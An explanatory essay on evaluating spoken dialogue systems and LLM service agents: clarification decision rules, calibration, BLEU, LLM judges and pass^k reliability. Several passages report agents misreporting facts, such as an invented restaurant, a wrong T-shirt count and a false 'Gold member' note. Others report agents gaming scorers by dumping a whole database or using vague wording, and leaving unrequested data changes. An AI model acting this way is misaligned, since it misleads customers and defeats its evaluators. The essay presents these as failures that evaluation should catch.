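For the next experiment, described in *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues checked each user's report against the assigned task. They trained BUDS only on the 1,081 of 1,274 conversations in which the two agreed. In a final test with about 400 conversations per version, this version succeeded in 96.8% of conversations, compared with 93.5% and 91.2% for versions trained on 10,000 and 100,000 simulated conversations. Training on about a thousand real conversations therefore worked better than training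 on a hundred thousand simulated ones, and the additional simulated training may have made the system worse by fitting it too closely to the simulator.

However, the final success rates apparently come from users' own ratings, which the researchers had just found too unreliable to learn from. Filtering also discards conversations that satisfied the user but failed the objective check, so the system is never penalised for them. Using the objective check as the reward would penalise them. Both methods require knowing the user's goal, and a company serving real customers usually doesn't know it.

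### Why companies kept their flow charts

Companies hardly used any of this. According to Orange's *From research to industry*, a French appointment-booking service was one of very few commercial successes for dialogue strategies learned by trial and error.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) explains why developers find a learned dialogue strategy harder to fix than a flow chart. If a customer complains that the system did something odd after a particular series of exchanges, a developer with a flow chart can change that one step. A learned strategy has no such step to edit, so the developer has to adjust the reward or the list of states and train again, which may change what the system does elsewhere. Adding a new variable after deployment also means retraining the whole strategy.

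The reward was also hard to define. Paek called it perhaps the most hand-crafted part of a method meant to replace hand-crafting, because the system's behaviour depends heavily on numbers that designers set by intuition. A fixed penalty per turn also suits a traveller buying a ticket better than one browsing holiday prices. Six years later, El Asri (2012) still found no general framework for defining the reward.

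In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008), Paek and Pieraccini extended the argument to what companies owe their customers. Developers have to guarantee that "no unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour", as Vaht puts it in a presentation on the article. Every call must end with the task done or with a planned fallback, and the customer tests the system against a written specification. Paek and Pieraccini's compromise lets developers control the overall flow and automate small decisions within it, such as when to confirm.

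Williams, at AT&T, worked on a similar combination of commercial practice and automatic optimisation. The hand-written lists of allowed moves are one form of this combination. They address the objection about control quite well, but not the one about the reward, since somebody still has to specify how bad a wrong booking is.

Paek also criticised the evidence because researchers often compared learned strategies with hand-written ones that nobody had tuned for the same reward, which gave the learned ones an unfair advantage. The 2008 HIS trial partly avoided this because it measured success directly and included a trained baseline that the group had spent considerable effort on.

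LLM agents would fail the specification test by a wide margin. Editing a sentence in an agent's instructions is a much easier way to change its behaviour than adjusting a reward, but the developer can't predict exactly what else the edit will change. The part of the old compromise that still works is enforcing the most important limits in the tools, where the agent can't override them.

### The decision rule as a test for agents

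The inequality for when to ask does not depend on how the system works, so an evaluator can use it to test whether an LLM agent asks when the stakes justify a question and acts without asking when they don't.

A task that asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email can have four versions. The thread holds either one or two emails with that subject, and the recipient is either a colleague in the next office or a client of a competitor. An agent that follows the rule forwards the email without asking when there is only one, and asks when there are two and the recipient is the client. When there are two and the recipient is the colleague, whether it asks depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. Comparing the agent's behavior across the four versions is more informative than counting its questions, because an agent that asks at random could have the same count.

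Scoring such a test requires a penalty for each question. Suppose half the tasks are clear and half are ambiguous between two equally likely meanings, with the same rewards as in the booking example. If the penalty is 1 point, an ideal agent averages 19.5 points, one that always asks averages 19, and one that never asks averages 10, so always asking is nearly ideal. If the penalty is 5 points, always asking averages 15 and the ideal is 17.5. τ-bench's only constraint on questions is its limit on conversation length, so it can't penalise an agent for needless ones. A PARADISE-style survey could be used to set the penalty.

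Agents can also look things up, which telephone systems mostly could not. If the customer has only one booking in March, an airline agent can find its date in the database without asking. A good test should therefore count a question as unnecessary if the agent could have found the answer with its tools.

A confirmation has a further purpose that the POMDP calculation leaves out. To a timetable system it provides only information, so a system that is certain of the city has no reason to confirm. An agent may be certain what the customer wants and still need permission to charge $50 for it. Evaluators should therefore check required confirmations against the company rules and keep them out of the count of clarifying questions. (Neither kind would have prevented the false "Gold member" note.)

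A customer's "yes" isn't always informative either. The programmers who used GitHub Copilot agreed with most of its answers, right or wrong. Suppose customers approve 99% of correct summaries and 80% of incorrect ones. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that a summary is correct by only about 1.24, which raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.77. Asking "Shall I use the card ending in 1881 or the one ending in 4407?" is safer than asking the customer to approve one of them, because the customer can't answer it by agreeing.

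### What agents do with incomplete requests

Recent experiments suggest that LLMs often act too early. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and calling tools, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

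The same pieces in a single message gave about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording did not cause the loss. Laban and colleagues ran every task repeatedly and found that the models' best runs were only about 15% worse than before, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution early and then build on it even when later pieces contradicted the guess.

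A belief state is meant to prevent this mistake. A POMDP manager treats an early interpretation as one possibility among several and lowers its probability when new evidence contradicts it. An LLM's context contains the whole conversation, including its own wrong attempt, but nothing forces the model to weigh that attempt against the alternatives. When the simulated user repeated all the pieces of the request in a final message, the models recovered part of the loss. An agent might benefit similarly from writing out its current understanding of the request before acting.

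The experiment was more a test of whether models revise their assumptions than of whether they ask good questions, because the user kept supplying pieces of the instructions whether or not the model asked. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may lose much less performance. The method is still useful because an evaluator can apply it to any task whose complete instructions have a known answer.

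Ambig-SWE, which Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, directly tests asking for clarification. It builds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. The researchers used vaguer versions of the problem descriptions and compared agents given the full description, only the vague one, or the vague one and a simulated user who knew the missing details and could answer questions.

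Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over working from the vague description alone. But the models had trouble distinguishing vague requests from complete ones. When they did ask, they got useful information, so their main weakness was judging when a question was necessary.

### Finding out how sure an agent is

These tests show what an agent does, but not why. An agent that fails to ask may have been wrongly certain of the user's goal, or it may have been uncertain and gone ahead anyway. With a POMDP system, an engineer could tell which by reading the belief state, a table of probabilities for the possible goals. An LLM has no such table, and nobody could list every goal that a customer might describe in free text.

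The simplest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90%. Overconfidence does more harm when the stakes are high. If an agent reports 99.7% but is right only 90% of the time, it will book without asking in both versions of the example. Asking first would earn 19 points on average in either version, but booking without asking earns 16 if an error loses 20 points and −2 if an error loses 200.

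The reward used in training also affects calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training language models only on whether their answers are right makes their confidence less accurate, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer. They added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that reports 0.9 and is wrong loses 0.81, while one that reports 0.6 and is wrong loses 0.36. The penalty improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Their tasks were questions with known answers, so the benefit may not extend to judging what a customer wants.

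*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests include their scoring rule in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only above 90% confidence. An evaluator could test whether an agent follows this kind of rule, without measuring the agent's confidence, by giving it the same tasks with several different penalties and checking whether it asks for clarification more often as the penalty rises.

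An agent can also rebuild a belief state at the point where it uses a tool. A customer's goal may be open-ended, but a payment tool needs one card, and the profile lists only two. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It treats choosing a tool's inputs as a POMDP and calculates the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew the answer to a question. In the booking example with the smaller loss, that value is 10.9 points after one hearing of "Torino" and 0.8 after four, so a question with a 1-point penalty is worth asking only in the first case. The paper's agent handled 7% to 39% more of the ambiguous tasks than the alternatives tested, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions.

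That restores the old slots for the last step of a task, where most of the irreversible damage happens. It doesn't help if the agent misunderstood the request and chose the wrong tool, or if the right value isn't on its list. The probabilities still come from a language model, so an evaluator has to check them against outcomes.

When the stakes are high, this check takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an agent goes wrong in fewer than one in 200 of the bookings it makes without asking, an evaluator would need to see about 600 such bookings without an error. It will usually be easier to require confirmation for every action that is hard to reverse, and to let the agent use its own judgment only when a mistake would be easy to fix.

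## Scoring free text: reference answers, overlap and LLM judges

Requiring confirmation protects a customer only if the agent describes the action truthfully. The final database and the log of tool calls don't show this, so an evaluator also has to score the agent's text. Researchers have been looking for an automatic way to do this since about 1990.

### Answers between a minimum and a maximum

In 1990 research groups funded by DARPA adopted a common test called ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, in which people asked a database about flights. Agreeing on a notation for the meaning of a question seemed too hard, so the groups scored systems on their answers. Annotators wrote a database query for each recorded question, and a program compared the query's result with the system's answer.

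Accepting only one answer would have been too strict, because a system asked for flights that arrive before noon can reasonably list them with or without their arrival times. The annotators therefore followed the rules in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Minimal and Maximal Reference Answers* (1992). The minimal answer contains only what the user explicitly asked for. The maximal answer adds whatever a system had to look up to find the minimal answer, such as the arrival times, and whatever the minimal answer describes, such as the aircraft that each seating capacity belongs to. A system's answer had to include everything in the minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one.

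The upper limit stopped a system from passing by returning the whole database, a trick that still works against τ-bench's string checks.

*Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, by Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, reports that a document of only ten pages defined vague phrases such as "mid-afternoon" for about 10,000 questions. Even so, 328 of the 1,002 utterances in the November 1992 test had no usable reference answer.

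They also describe several faults in the method. If a system recognizes "Tuesday" as "Wednesday" and every flight runs daily, its answer counts as correct, although a user who sees Wednesday's flights will reasonably think it is wrong. Only database answers could be correct, so any question from the system counted as an error. Walker and colleagues generalized this objection. One system might answer a broad request with a summary, another with a full list and a third by asking for more detail, and a reference written for one can't score the others. An agent that sensibly asks which of two credit cards to charge would fail under this method.

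The ATIS score counted a wrong answer as two errors and a missing answer as one. An experiment with one system suggested a weight of only 1.25 for wrong answers, because users noticed 90% of the errors before asking their next question. For LLM agents, the weight should probably be higher than two, because users can miss most of an assistant's errors, as the GitHub Copilot study showed.

In October 1992 Hirschman and colleagues tried a method much like today's LLM judging, except that people read the logs and graded every system response, including questions and error messages. This took 5 to 15 minutes per task, and any two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time.

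### Counting shared words

When systems began to compose their own sentences, researchers borrowed scores from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of adjacent words:

BLEU-2 = *b* × √(*P*₁ × *P*₂)

*P*₁ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, *P*₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and *b* lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference.

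Suppose a customer asks what a change would cost, and the reference is "The fee to change your flight is $50."

| Reply | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fee to change your flight is $15." | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 0.87 |
| "You would pay $50 to change it." | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0.23 |
| "Which of your two flights do you mean?" | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The false reply scores almost four times as high as the true one. The question scores zero, even if it is the best of the three replies because the customer has two bookings.

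Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested such scores on casual conversations from Twitter and technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. Volunteers rated 100 replies from each source on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows Spearman's correlation between each score and the human ratings:

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
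| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Word vectors represent meanings as lists of numbers, so different words with similar meanings can match, but scores based on them did no better than BLEU. With 100 replies, each low correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the order of the scores is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between every score and the human raters is far too large to be chance.

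The conversations were open-ended, with one reference per reply. Liu and colleagues thought BLEU might work better in narrow tasks, such as turning a fixed dialogue act into a sentence, but nobody had checked. An agent chooses what to say as well as how to say it, so its replies probably vary more than sentences written for a fixed dialogue act.

They also found that the word-vector scores separated some systems from others with very narrow margins of error but hardly tracked human ratings. A developer could easily have mistaken that precision for evidence of quality, and the same risk applies to any automatic score.

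### Metrics trained to imitate raters

Liu and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human ratings, but noted that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them. Researchers proposed many new metrics, and *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 of them on ten datasets.

Trained metrics depend heavily on their training data. Deriu and colleagues point out that a model that imitates human judges needs human ratings collected beforehand, and these may not suit a new kind of system. Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) make a similar criticism of the metric FED in *The Behavior Gap*. FED relies on a model trained on Reddit discussions, so it is of limited use for task-oriented conversations.

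The $15 reply is as fluent and relevant as the $50 reply, so a metric whose only input is the conversation has no basis for scoring one above the other, even with better training data. Its input must also include the company's rules.

### What a reference can still check

No set of reference answers can cover every good reply to an open-ended request. Resemblance to a reference is also the wrong measure, because altering one word can make a reply false without changing any database record.

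*TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo et al., 2025) gives an example from MultiWOZ in which a user wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The database has none, but the system says it has found one and offers to book a table. The user then asks for European food, the system finds three places, and the conversation still gets full marks for both inform and success.

In the second example, a τ-bench customer asks how many T-shirt options are available. The correct answer is 10. The agent says 12 but still passes, apparently because it gives the shirts as a numbered list and the scoring software finds the string "10" at the start of the tenth item.

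Part of the ATIS method would still work here if the minimum and maximum applied to facts instead of whole answers. For the flight change, the reply must state a fee of $50 and no other fee. This rule accepts "You would pay $50 to change it" and rejects the $15 version, regardless of wording. More generally, an evaluator can list the facts a customer has to hear and require every price, date and name in the reply to match a tool result or the company's rules. The check should also cover the timing of required disclosures, because the customer needs to hear about a fee before the agent charges it.

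A program can compare figures reliably, but it needs to know what each figure refers to. If the fee is $50, the reply "The fee is no longer $50" contains the right amount but is false. Scoring the reply therefore still requires interpreting the sentence, which is a more limited job than deciding whether the whole reply is good.

Baidya and colleagues keep human replies as references but compare dialogue acts, such as asking a question or giving information, instead of words. As in MultiWOZ scoring, the agent replies to a recorded conversation, and a program checks whether its reply performs the same acts as the human expert's. On real customer-support calls, an agent built on GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.464. Comparing acts avoids BLEU's problem with wording, but Walker and colleagues' objection still applies, because an agent loses points for asking a useful question that the expert didn't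 ask. The program that labels the acts reached an F1 of about 0.75 against human labels, so some of the measured difference between the agent and the expert may come from labeling errors.

### Rubrics for LLM judges

LLM judges can assess a reply however it is worded, without comparing it to a reference answer. Useful automatic judges arrived with models that could write good replies themselves, so Liu and colleagues' suspicion was roughly right.

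Acikgoz and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. For each turn, it reads the conversation, the database results and the agent's reply. It then scores from 1 to 5 how well the reply fits the conversation, agrees with the database and follows the rules for the service, and gives a written reason for each score. The judge also compares pairs of whole conversations and picks the better one or calls them equal. These verdicts determine each agent's Elo rating, which, as in chess, rises more after a win against a stronger opponent.

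The reply that invented a Caribbean restaurant scored 2, 1 and 1, averaging 1.33. The reply about T-shirts averaged 3. The judge flagged something wrong with the number 12, but one of its reasons mentions 10 shirts and another 11, so a program should do the counting.

Averaging over turns can also hide a serious error. A conversation with six perfect turns and one that mentions an invented restaurant averages 4.48, almost the same as the 4.49 overall average of o1, the best of the nine models tested. An evaluator looking for harmful statements should report the lowest-scoring turn.

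*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses separate judges for conversation quality and success. Each of its 2,620 problems starts with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, followed by two more requests. The quality rubric weights correctness at 30%, consistency, relevance and efficiency at 20% each, and adaptability at 10%. The success judge decides whether the agent fully met each request.

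Quality scores and request fulfillment rates rank the nine agents very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score, 0.817, but fulfilled 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.809 and fulfilled 69.6%, the highest rate.

In one problem, the user asks about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of brands ends at Lenovo and leaves out Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini fetched the list and gave up on all three requests. It scored 0.925 for quality and zero for success. Opus 4.8 said the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It scored 0.60 for quality and full marks for success. An agent scores higher on the quality rubric if it says little and never contradicts its tools. The success judge can also be wrong to reward answers from memory. They may help when a user asks about a phone's features,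 but an airline wouldn't want an agent to quote fees from memory.

The rubric's weights are as arbitrary as those in the PARADISE satisfaction survey. Leaving out efficiency puts Opus 4.8 ahead, 0.86 to 0.85, but GPT-5.4-mini would still rank second. Changing the weights therefore does not make the rubric a measure of success.

### How well judges agree with people

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a narrower kind of judgment, in which the judge checks whether an agent achieved specific subgoals of a task. The table compares it with the two rubrics:

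| What the judge decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Score for a turn, 1 to 5 (Acikgoz and colleagues) | AC1 0.56 |
| Quality of a conversation on five aspects (Gholami and colleagues) | weighted kappa 0.53 |
| Whether the agent fully met a request (Gholami and colleagues) | kappa 0.68 |
| Whether the agent achieved a subgoal (*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*) | kappa 0.71 to 0.93 |

LLM judges seem to agree with people better on narrow questions than on general quality. The evidence is thin, since the subgoal results come from four τ²-bench samples of only 27 to 42 subgoals each. People also find general quality hard to judge. The raters in the study by Acikgoz and colleagues agreed with each other no better than the judge agreed with them, at 0.56, although that figure comes from only five conversations.

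The coefficients in the table are not interchangeable. Kappa, familiar from PARADISE, corrects agreement for chance, which matters most when nearly all replies are good. Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 replies:

| | Person: good | Person: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 88 | 6 |
| Judge: bad | 4 | 2 |

The person and the judge agree on 90 of the 100 replies. But the person marks 92% as good and the judge marks 94%, so they would agree by chance in 0.92 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 87% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. The judge misses six of the eight bad replies. A judge that marked every reply as good would agree with the person on 92 replies, but its kappa would be 0. If half of the replies were bad and the two agreed on 45 good and 45 bad ones, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

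The 90% agreement between the ATIS evaluators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses they marked as correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early test of LLM judges, also defines agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and person give the same verdict, with no correction for chance.

This problem also occurs in real evaluations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people judged whether an agent had followed company rules in 120 airline and retail conversations. At first they agreed in 65% of cases. After they met to clarify the criterion and judged again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was only 0.31, because both now marked more conversations as compliant. If two people can't agree on what breaks a rule, their labels aren't a reliable standard for an LLM judge.

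Acikgoz and colleagues avoided ordinary kappa because nearly 90% of their raters' scores were 4 or 5. They used AC1 and Randolph's kappa, which subtract less for chance when scores are so lopsided. This is defensible, because two careful raters can get a low kappa just because there were few bad replies. But the judge in the example above gets 0.80 on Randolph's kappa and 0.89 on AC1, while the judge that marks everything as good gets higher values, 0.84 and 0.91. These coefficients can't show whether a judge detects bad replies, so an evaluator should report how many of the bad replies the judge caught and how many good ones it rejected.

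### Where judges go wrong

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* shows why those two figures matter, since a judge can be consistent and still often be wrong. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini read 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own check in only 56.2% of cases. Compared with human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. It agreed with the human labels in 58.4% of cases, only slightly more than the 56.8% it would have reached by passing every conversation.

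GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and stronger ones do better. In 11 of the conversations that people labelled, the agent had changed data when it should not have. The small judge passed all 11, and the strongest judge tested passed 6. When the strongest judge also received the company's rules, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations, so a company that looked only at the errors it caught would have overrated it.

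Other researchers have documented that judges can also favour an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. Evaluators can reduce position bias by presenting each pair in both orders, and a judge's bias towards its own model's answers by using a judge from a different model family. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several interleaved tasks, changed the judge's model family and found that its scores moved by less than four points. But two models can make the same mistake, and *ATOD* acknowledges that this comparison does not replace several independent human annotators.

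Judges may also fail to penalize vagueness. When Gholami and colleagues used a judge to score simulated users, messages from GPT-4o-mini contained about half as many names and other specific details as those from another model, but received almost the same score. An agent could similarly keep its score by saying "a fee may apply", which is never false but doesn't tell the customer whether they will be charged. Checking replies against a list of facts the customer must be told would catch this.

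A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. In *ToolTurns*, the success judge sees only the tool results for the current request. It flagged a customer's wallet balances as invented by the agent, although a tool had returned them during the previous request. In another case, a time-zone tool ignored daylight saving time, the agent corrected the error, and the judge failed the agent for disagreeing with the tool. Giving the judge the whole log would fix only the first problem.

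Evaluators can test for some of these faults with little effort by planting errors. They can take replies known to be right, change $50 to $15 or delete a required disclosure, and check whether the judge flags the error. If it flags all 60 planted errors of one kind, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 such errors. The test also needs to include the original replies, since a judge that fails every reply would flag all 60 too. People still need to label a sample of real conversations, because agents will make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

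## Succeeding every time: reliability across repeated attempts

A database check, a list of required facts and an LLM judge each score one conversation at a time. An evaluator who runs each task once learns the agent's average success rate. An airline also needs to know whether an agent that changed a booking correctly today would do so again tomorrow.

### Tasks, users and repeated runs

Results vary because some tasks are harder than others, some users are harder to serve, and an agent may behave differently when the same user repeats the same task.

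Evaluators of dialogue systems mostly studied differences between tasks and between users. Walker and colleagues chose kappa to compare tasks of different difficulty, and CSELT tested its systems on both newcomers and laboratory staff. Repeating identical calls would have taught them little about a system that followed a flow chart. If a second call went differently, the cause was usually the caller's wording, voice or telephone line.

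An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in a conversation can lead to a different question, then a different tool call and a different refund. Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token. Even then, small rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change which token is most probable.

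*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs. It is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if all the variation comes from repeated runs. For voice agents the share can be low. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice agents five times on each of 213 customer-service scenarios. In the systems whose variance it analysed, repeated runs accounted for 53% to 100% of the variance in scores computed by a program, such as whether the final database was correct. The simulated caller also varies from run to run, so the agent isn't responsible for all of that variance.

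### Computing pass^k

To estimate pass^k, τ-bench's measure of success in all of *k* attempts, an evaluator runs a task *n* times, counts the successes, *c*, and calculates

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The result is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

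Suppose an agent changes a booking correctly in 8 of 10 runs, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^4. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs and 70 ways to choose four of the eight successful ones, so the estimate is 70/210 ≈ 0.33.

Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives a higher figure, 0.8⁴ = 0.41. That would be correct if the agent's true success rate were exactly 0.8, but 0.8 is only an estimate from ten runs. An agent with that true rate will sometimes succeed nine times in ten and sometimes seven, and the fourth power overestimates its reliability in the first case by more than it underestimates it in the second. Over many sets of ten runs, this shortcut would average 0.47 for such an agent, while the first formula would average the correct value, 0.41.

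The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, estimated as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). For the same ten runs, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed, so any four include a success. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that succeeded.

### Two agents with the same average

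Two hypothetical airline agents each handle ten kinds of request equally often. The predictable agent always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two. The erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time at every kind.

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| pass^20 | 80% | 1% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |

The predictable agent is much easier to deploy. Testing reveals the two kinds of request it can't handle, and the airline can send those to its staff. With the erratic agent, any request might fail, so someone would have to check every conversation. But the predictable agent is little better if the airline can't identify those two kinds of request before the agent starts work on them.

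The erratic agent would be better if the airline could detect each failure, undo it and try again. That is usually impossible in customer service, because nobody has a known correct outcome to check a live request against.

### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found two real agents that differ in much the same way. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In 30 tasks the final reply must also meet a stated requirement. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task:

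| | Kimi-K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 57.37% | 58.31% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 93.89% | 71.01% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 68 (13.4%) | 231 (45.6%) |
| Tasks never solved | 31 (6.1%) | 147 (29.0%) |
| Tasks with mixed results | 408 (80.5%) | 129 (25.4%) |
| Published pass^20 | 17.60% | 46.89% |

The published pass^20 is higher than the share of tasks solved every time because Li and colleagues used the shortcut, (*c*/*n*)²⁰. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.36 instead of 0. They chose the shortcut because, with 20 runs, the other formula gives 0 to every task that failed even once, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

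GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have indistinguishable average success rates, but the published standard errors imply that differences between tasks account for about 85% of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's results and only about 47% in Kimi-K3's. A company that wants an unattended agent should prefer GPT-6 Astra, provided the company can identify which tasks not to give it. Kimi-K3 may be the more promising model to train further, because it has solved almost every task at least once.

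A company can't reach Kimi-K3's 93.89% simply by trying again. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some data and then ended the conversation normally, so nothing obvious would have prompted a second attempt. In 43%, the agent had left a change in the database that the task did not call for, and a second attempt would have started from the incorrect data.

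If an agent succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs of a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 86%. To show that the rate is above 99% at the same confidence level, the evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure.

Repetition also magnifies faults in the simulated user. If the simulated user's mistakes cause 1% of conversations to fail, even a perfect agent's pass^20 is only 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Bogavelli and colleagues checked for such faults before scoring and had to rerun 12% of the conversations across the four systems they examined. In an audit of the Thinkingbox conversations, LLM judges flagged 6.3% of the simulated users' follow-up messages as unsupported by the brief or the conversation, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Some of the inconsistency in the table may therefore come from the simulated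 users.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1 five times through 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100 across runs, yet half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the overall score.

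### Why an agent's runs differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates the causes of unreliability using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only 36% in all ten.

Removing random sampling, an obvious possible cause of this inconsistency, had mixed effects. With deterministic output, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. Determinism would help even less in customer service, because customers word the same request differently. Small differences in input can affect an agent's reliability. After cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet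 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, which raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. They based the clarifications on the scoring scripts, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the scripts would check. The result is still plausible, because an agent that has to guess what a request means may guess differently each time. A customer-service agent can ask the user what they mean, so testing whether it asks at the right moments partly tests its reliability.

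A newer agent was far steadier on the same benchmark. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It solved 42 every time, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on only two. Its runs still varied, and cleaning up one spreadsheet took from two to seven batches of actions. LLM agents are therefore not inevitably inconsistent. But the same model had mixed results on a quarter of the Thinkingbox tasks, where it also had to question a user and apply company rules. Thinkingbox also ran each task 20 times rather than five, which gave the model more chances to fail.

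### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

An agent can have a high pass^k and still fail when a customer rephrases a request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
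- Robustness is how much of its success an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters.

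They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. They mainly found that accuracy improved greatly over those two years while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents became better at judging their own chances of success but not much more consistent. Most coped well with failing tools, but some still had trouble when an instruction was reworded.

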